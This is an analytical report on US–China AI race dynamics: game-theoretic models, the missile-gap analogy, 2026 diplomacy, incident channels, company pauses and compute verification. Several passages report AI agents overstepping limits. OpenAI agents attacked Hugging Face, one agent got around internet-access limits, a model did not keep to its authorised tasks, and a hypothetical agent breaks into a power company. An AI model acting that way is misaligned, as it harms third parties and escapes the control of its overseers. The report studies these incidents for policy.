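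| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Racing is most tempting when the states are close. If the frontrunner leads by 0.1, a laggard that raced alone would overtake it, so the frontrunner cannot count on winning if it goes slowly. If it leads by 0.2, it would probably win even against a laggard that raced, so it is more willing to pause. In these results, mutual racing is a greater danger when one state is slightly ahead than when the two are level, because the laggard has more to gain by speeding up. A gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI may fall in this dangerous range, although nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units.

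A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser. If the loser got 30 percent of what the winner got, the value of *C* above which two equally capable states would have no reason to break the pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The size of a compounding lead therefore matters even to people who oppose racing. If knowledge leaks quickly and the follower soon shares the benefits, the winner's advantage is small and there is less reason to race.

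Uncertainty has a similar effect. When the states are less sure what superintelligence requires, a little extra speed is less likely to decide the contest. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, the point at which equally capable states always pause falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Confident predictions that AGI is one or two years away could therefore make restraint harder.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the same figure used in the worked example. They chose it after looking at surveys in which researchers' median estimate for human extinction was often around 5 percent, while an earlier group put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Lowering the risk to 5 percent in the worked example would raise the threshold for a trust game from a *C* of 2.33 to 9.

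They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. This is reasonable evidence of public and scientific opinion, but weaker evidence of what the model depends on, which is the beliefs of the few leaders who would decide whether to race.

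### A race that lasts for years

RAND researchers use a similar model but emphasise the obstacles to cooperation more. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Acceleration by either one exposes both to a cost *c*. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If *w* is the chance that a cautious country still beats a racing one, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma when:

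(0.5 − *w*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the average gain from racing against a cautious rival. When it is smaller than *c*, the contest is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here is the same as a trust game. In the worked example, the left side is 0.5, and the expected cost of racing alone reaches 0.5 when *C* is 2.33, so the two thresholds match.

Anything that raises *w* makes restraint easier. Suppose accelerating improves a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 60 percent, because most of the delay comes from building power plants or running experiments. Then *w* is 0.4, and a loss equal to just a tenth of the difference between *A* and *B* is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma.

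Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. Until then, both benefit from ordinary improvements in AI. If AGI seems far away, these benefits matter more than the prize for building it. Suppose racing alone would bring a country a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the country will stay cautious as long as caution brings it at least 1.1 more a year than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, caution must bring at least 10 more a year.

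The countries might also agree to stay cautious under the threat that if either accelerates, both will race permanently. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can keep both cautious, but only if they are better off in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual racing. That condition may be hard to meet when faster development also attracts customers and investors.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the dangers and have some way to coordinate. Restraint can last under largely the same conditions in their model as in Roussel and colleagues'. Their conclusion sounds less hopeful mainly because the two models differ on whether governments already fear a catastrophe enough. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that risks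 that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### The missile gap

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. Countries that misjudge each other can race when neither needs to. Suppose that *C* is 5 for both countries in the worked example, but each believes the other's *C* is only 1. Each expects its rival to race and so races too, and both end up with −0.325 instead of the 0.5 they could have had.

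The United States made a mistake of this kind between 1957 and 1961. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months later. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the United States was behind, partly because of secret photographs from spy planes, but these covered only part of the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign.

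Satellite photographs then showed how wrong the estimates were. In September 1961, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which meant that the gap was in the United States' favor.

Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for more Minuteman missiles and missile submarines, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union built up its own forces and by about 1970 had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

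In Richardson's equations, an error like this can turn a build-up that would have settled into one that never stops. This happens to the two countries that settled at $100 billion each if one of them always believes that its rival has twice as many arms as it really has. That country's response to its rival's actual arms doubles, which is enough to keep the build-up going even though the other country sees everything correctly.

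Misperception was only one cause of the missile build-up. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Kennedy continued the build-up after satellites had disproved the missile gap. Contracts and promises based on a false belief can remain after better information corrects it. The Soviet Union had other reasons to expand its arsenal, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

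The missile gap seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer. In their model, teams that know nothing about their rivals consider every level of ability equally likely, whereas American officials often assumed something closer to the worst. Ignorance may therefore make a race safer only when rivals do not assume the worst about what they don't know.

AI is harder to count than missiles, so it leaves more room for such fears. Assessments of its abilities are also imprecise and often wrong, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so a government could misjudge its own AI as well as its rival's.

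### What the models leave out

Smith notes that three countries can have a runaway arms race even if each pair would settle on its own. Suppose the United States reacts to both Chinese and Russian arms, while China and Russia react only to American ones. With the numbers from the example in which two countries settled at $100 billion, the build-up never stops, because the United States would be responding to two rivals and each rival would see the whole American response as a threat. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to make a pause harder.

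Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control how quickly their countries develop AI. But companies also race against others in their own country, so a Chinese pause would do little to slow OpenAI if its managers were mainly worried about Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits this competition better because it allows any number of teams, and in most cases adding teams increases the danger. A government that wanted to pause would first have to make its own companies stop.

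The models leave out domestic politics by treating a country as one person who weighs its long-term interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to think about the next election, which may reward a choice that harms the country later. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that some leaders might also want superintelligence quickly for a personal reason, because it could save them from dying of old age.

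Roussel and colleagues leave out two options between racing and pausing. A government could keep developing AI while spending more on safety, or it could start to race after a rival had built superintelligence, if the rival did not use it to stop others. The chance of such a late second attempt could raise the total risk.

None of the models explains how one country would find out what the other had chosen. In a trust game, inspections could give each side enough confidence in the other to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, inspections would not help, because each country would race even if it knew that the other had paused. If the contest continues for years, inspections do help, since countries can punish only the cheating they discover.

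Inspectors might also learn things that make a race worse. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that it can be dangerous for rivals to know exactly how close they are to each other. An inspection that confirmed a country was keeping to a pause, without revealing how good its AI was, would avoid much of this danger. Such an inspection would be hard to design, because to check whether a company is training a more powerful model, inspectors may have to learn something about how powerful the model is.

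## What restraint Washington and Beijing have shown

A government can show its rival that it wants to avoid a race by visibly giving something up. Talks are weaker evidence, because even a government that intends to race has reason to hold them, since they require it to give up little and may prevent an accidental war. Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed on a few principles and on a way to warn each other about accidents, but neither has agreed to develop AI more slowly.

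### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady relations, as climate talks had been, while the United States focused on security and technology governance.

In Lima later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither side gave up much, since leaders have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual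 Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worried that terrorists and criminals would misuse AI. Cooperation against such groups is relatively easy because it need not weaken either country's position in AI.

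Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, took charge of the new AI dialogue. They held a first session days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the summit the two countries agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Linking the AI and trade talks gives officials a regular reason to meet, but also makes it easier for either side to suspend the AI talks during a quarrel over tariffs or chips.

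Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described goes well beyond the Lima statement but is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

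The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Both armed forces would lose some of the speed they want from AI under a strict rule, but almost none under a loose one.

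Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier opposition to regulation. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release.

It is unclear whether the official exchange due by November took place. News reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation about AI but no separate session led by Bessent and He. The Chinese summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

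### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and could easily mistake it for deliberate escalation, a danger that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned about. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agent.

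The White House fact sheet on the September summit does not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Experts interviewed by the American government broadcaster VOA described how a channel might work:

1. Each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
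3. Technical staff on each side handle the notices, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.
4. If an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the matter quickly goes to both leaders.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for a notice is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Waiting for serious harm would avoid many of the notices about minor break-ins that Triolo's trigger could produce, but some warnings might then come only after people had been hurt.

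Washington can tell Beijing about an AI incident only as quickly as the company involved discovers it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI did not find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. If the target had been in China, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions before Washington could explain what had happened. A duty to report incidents would not have prevented that delay unless OpenAI had also monitored its agents more closely.

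A useful notice might have to explain how the agent got in, which could show the other side's hackers a weakness to exploit. It might also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects such sensitive information. The governments could limit a first notice to the time of the incident, the systems affected and how to stop the agent.

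A government that had ordered an attack could claim it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Records of what the AI agent did and what instructions it had received would be more convincing than a phone call, but they are also the records a company would least want to share.

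Countries can use such a channel without slowing their arms race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building up their missile forces for years. The AI channel is therefore good evidence that both governments fear an accidental conflict, but it does little to show that either wants to slow down.

### Calls to slow down

The clearest calls for restraint have come from inside the American AI industry. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing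 the Frontier".

Amodei said the United States should slow down without letting China overtake it, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, which cites the BBC. This condition leaves little room for an American pause. Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute estimate that followers are four to seven months behind on their measures, so if the United States alone paused for longer than that, it could use up its lead. A longer pause would require China to slow down too.

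Companies did pause some of their work in 2026:

- **August:** OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- **August:** Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- **September:** OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed an incident in which an agent got around limits on its internet access.
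- **September:** OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused without waiting for Chinese companies to do the same. Fear of an accident can therefore outweigh competition, at least for a few weeks and after something has gone wrong. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or before an incident. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer. The pauses were also companies' decisions about their own models, so they are little evidence of what either government would accept.

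### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

The day after the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". When he announced the joint guardrails the next day, he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

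His administration did act to slow China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Restricting China's access to chips is not restraint by the United States, and it may make China less willing to hold back. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

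Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for openness and shared benefit, and said that talk of threats and hostile competition only hindered the global governance of AI. 24tv.ua reports that Chang Jun Yan, a professor in Singapore, considers a deal almost impossible because AI has become central to national security and neither side is ready to slow down.

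China also has reason to refuse an equal slowdown because it would preserve the American lead. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their pace. The difference in ability stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to reach today's American level. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

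Global Times makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the newspaper called three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic for now because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. If Beijing reasons the same way about AI, it may accept limits only once it has caught up, or in return for something that helps it catch up, such as chips, though Washington is moving away from supplying them.

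This conduct fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game in which neither government expects the other to pause. It also fits governments that do not believe superintelligence is close enough to justify giving anything up. A limited offer to slow down if the other side did the same would help distinguish these explanations, but neither government is known to have made one.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

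China has put more effort into international cooperation on AI than into limits on its own development. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. At a summit in India of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi proposed an international community to develop open models. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

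The Trump administration rejects this approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". The two countries therefore agree on bilateral talks but not on what they should lead to.

Sharing models widely would shrink the winner's advantage, and with it the reason to race. Sharing also suits China, which is behind and so has less to lose from it than the United States. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so this kind of cooperation could make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals. The new organisation is evidence that China wants influence over how the world uses AI, but not that it is willing to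 develop AI more slowly.

### What each side could check

Neither country could put much trust in the other's promise to slow down without a way to check it. Analysts can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images of its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site that uses 100 megawatts could run roughly 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. But the images cannot show whether those chips are training a frontier model or serving customers.

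Limits on the size of data centres would also become less effective over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a data centre a ninth of the size can do the same training two years later.

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to look inside in his 2023 paper "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" It works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of part of the model it is working on.
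2. The company keeps an account of how it trained its models.
3. Inspectors choose some chips and check their records against the account, repeating parts of the training if necessary.
4. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can collect enough of them for a large secret project.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a company secretly used 5 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one used in that run.

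This works only if the records are honest and the inspectors know about all the chips. Smuggled chips would be missing from any count. China increasingly makes its own chips, so Washington would have to trust records from Huawei chips and Beijing records from Nvidia chips. Each might suspect the other's inspectors of coming to steal its models.

The understanding on military AI would be even harder to verify. An army could show inspectors a system that waits for an officer's approval, then remove that step with a software update after they leave. Incident notices are easier to check, because the country whose computers were attacked can compare the notice with its own records. This may be one reason the two governments could agree on a channel for incidents before agreeing on any limit to what they build.
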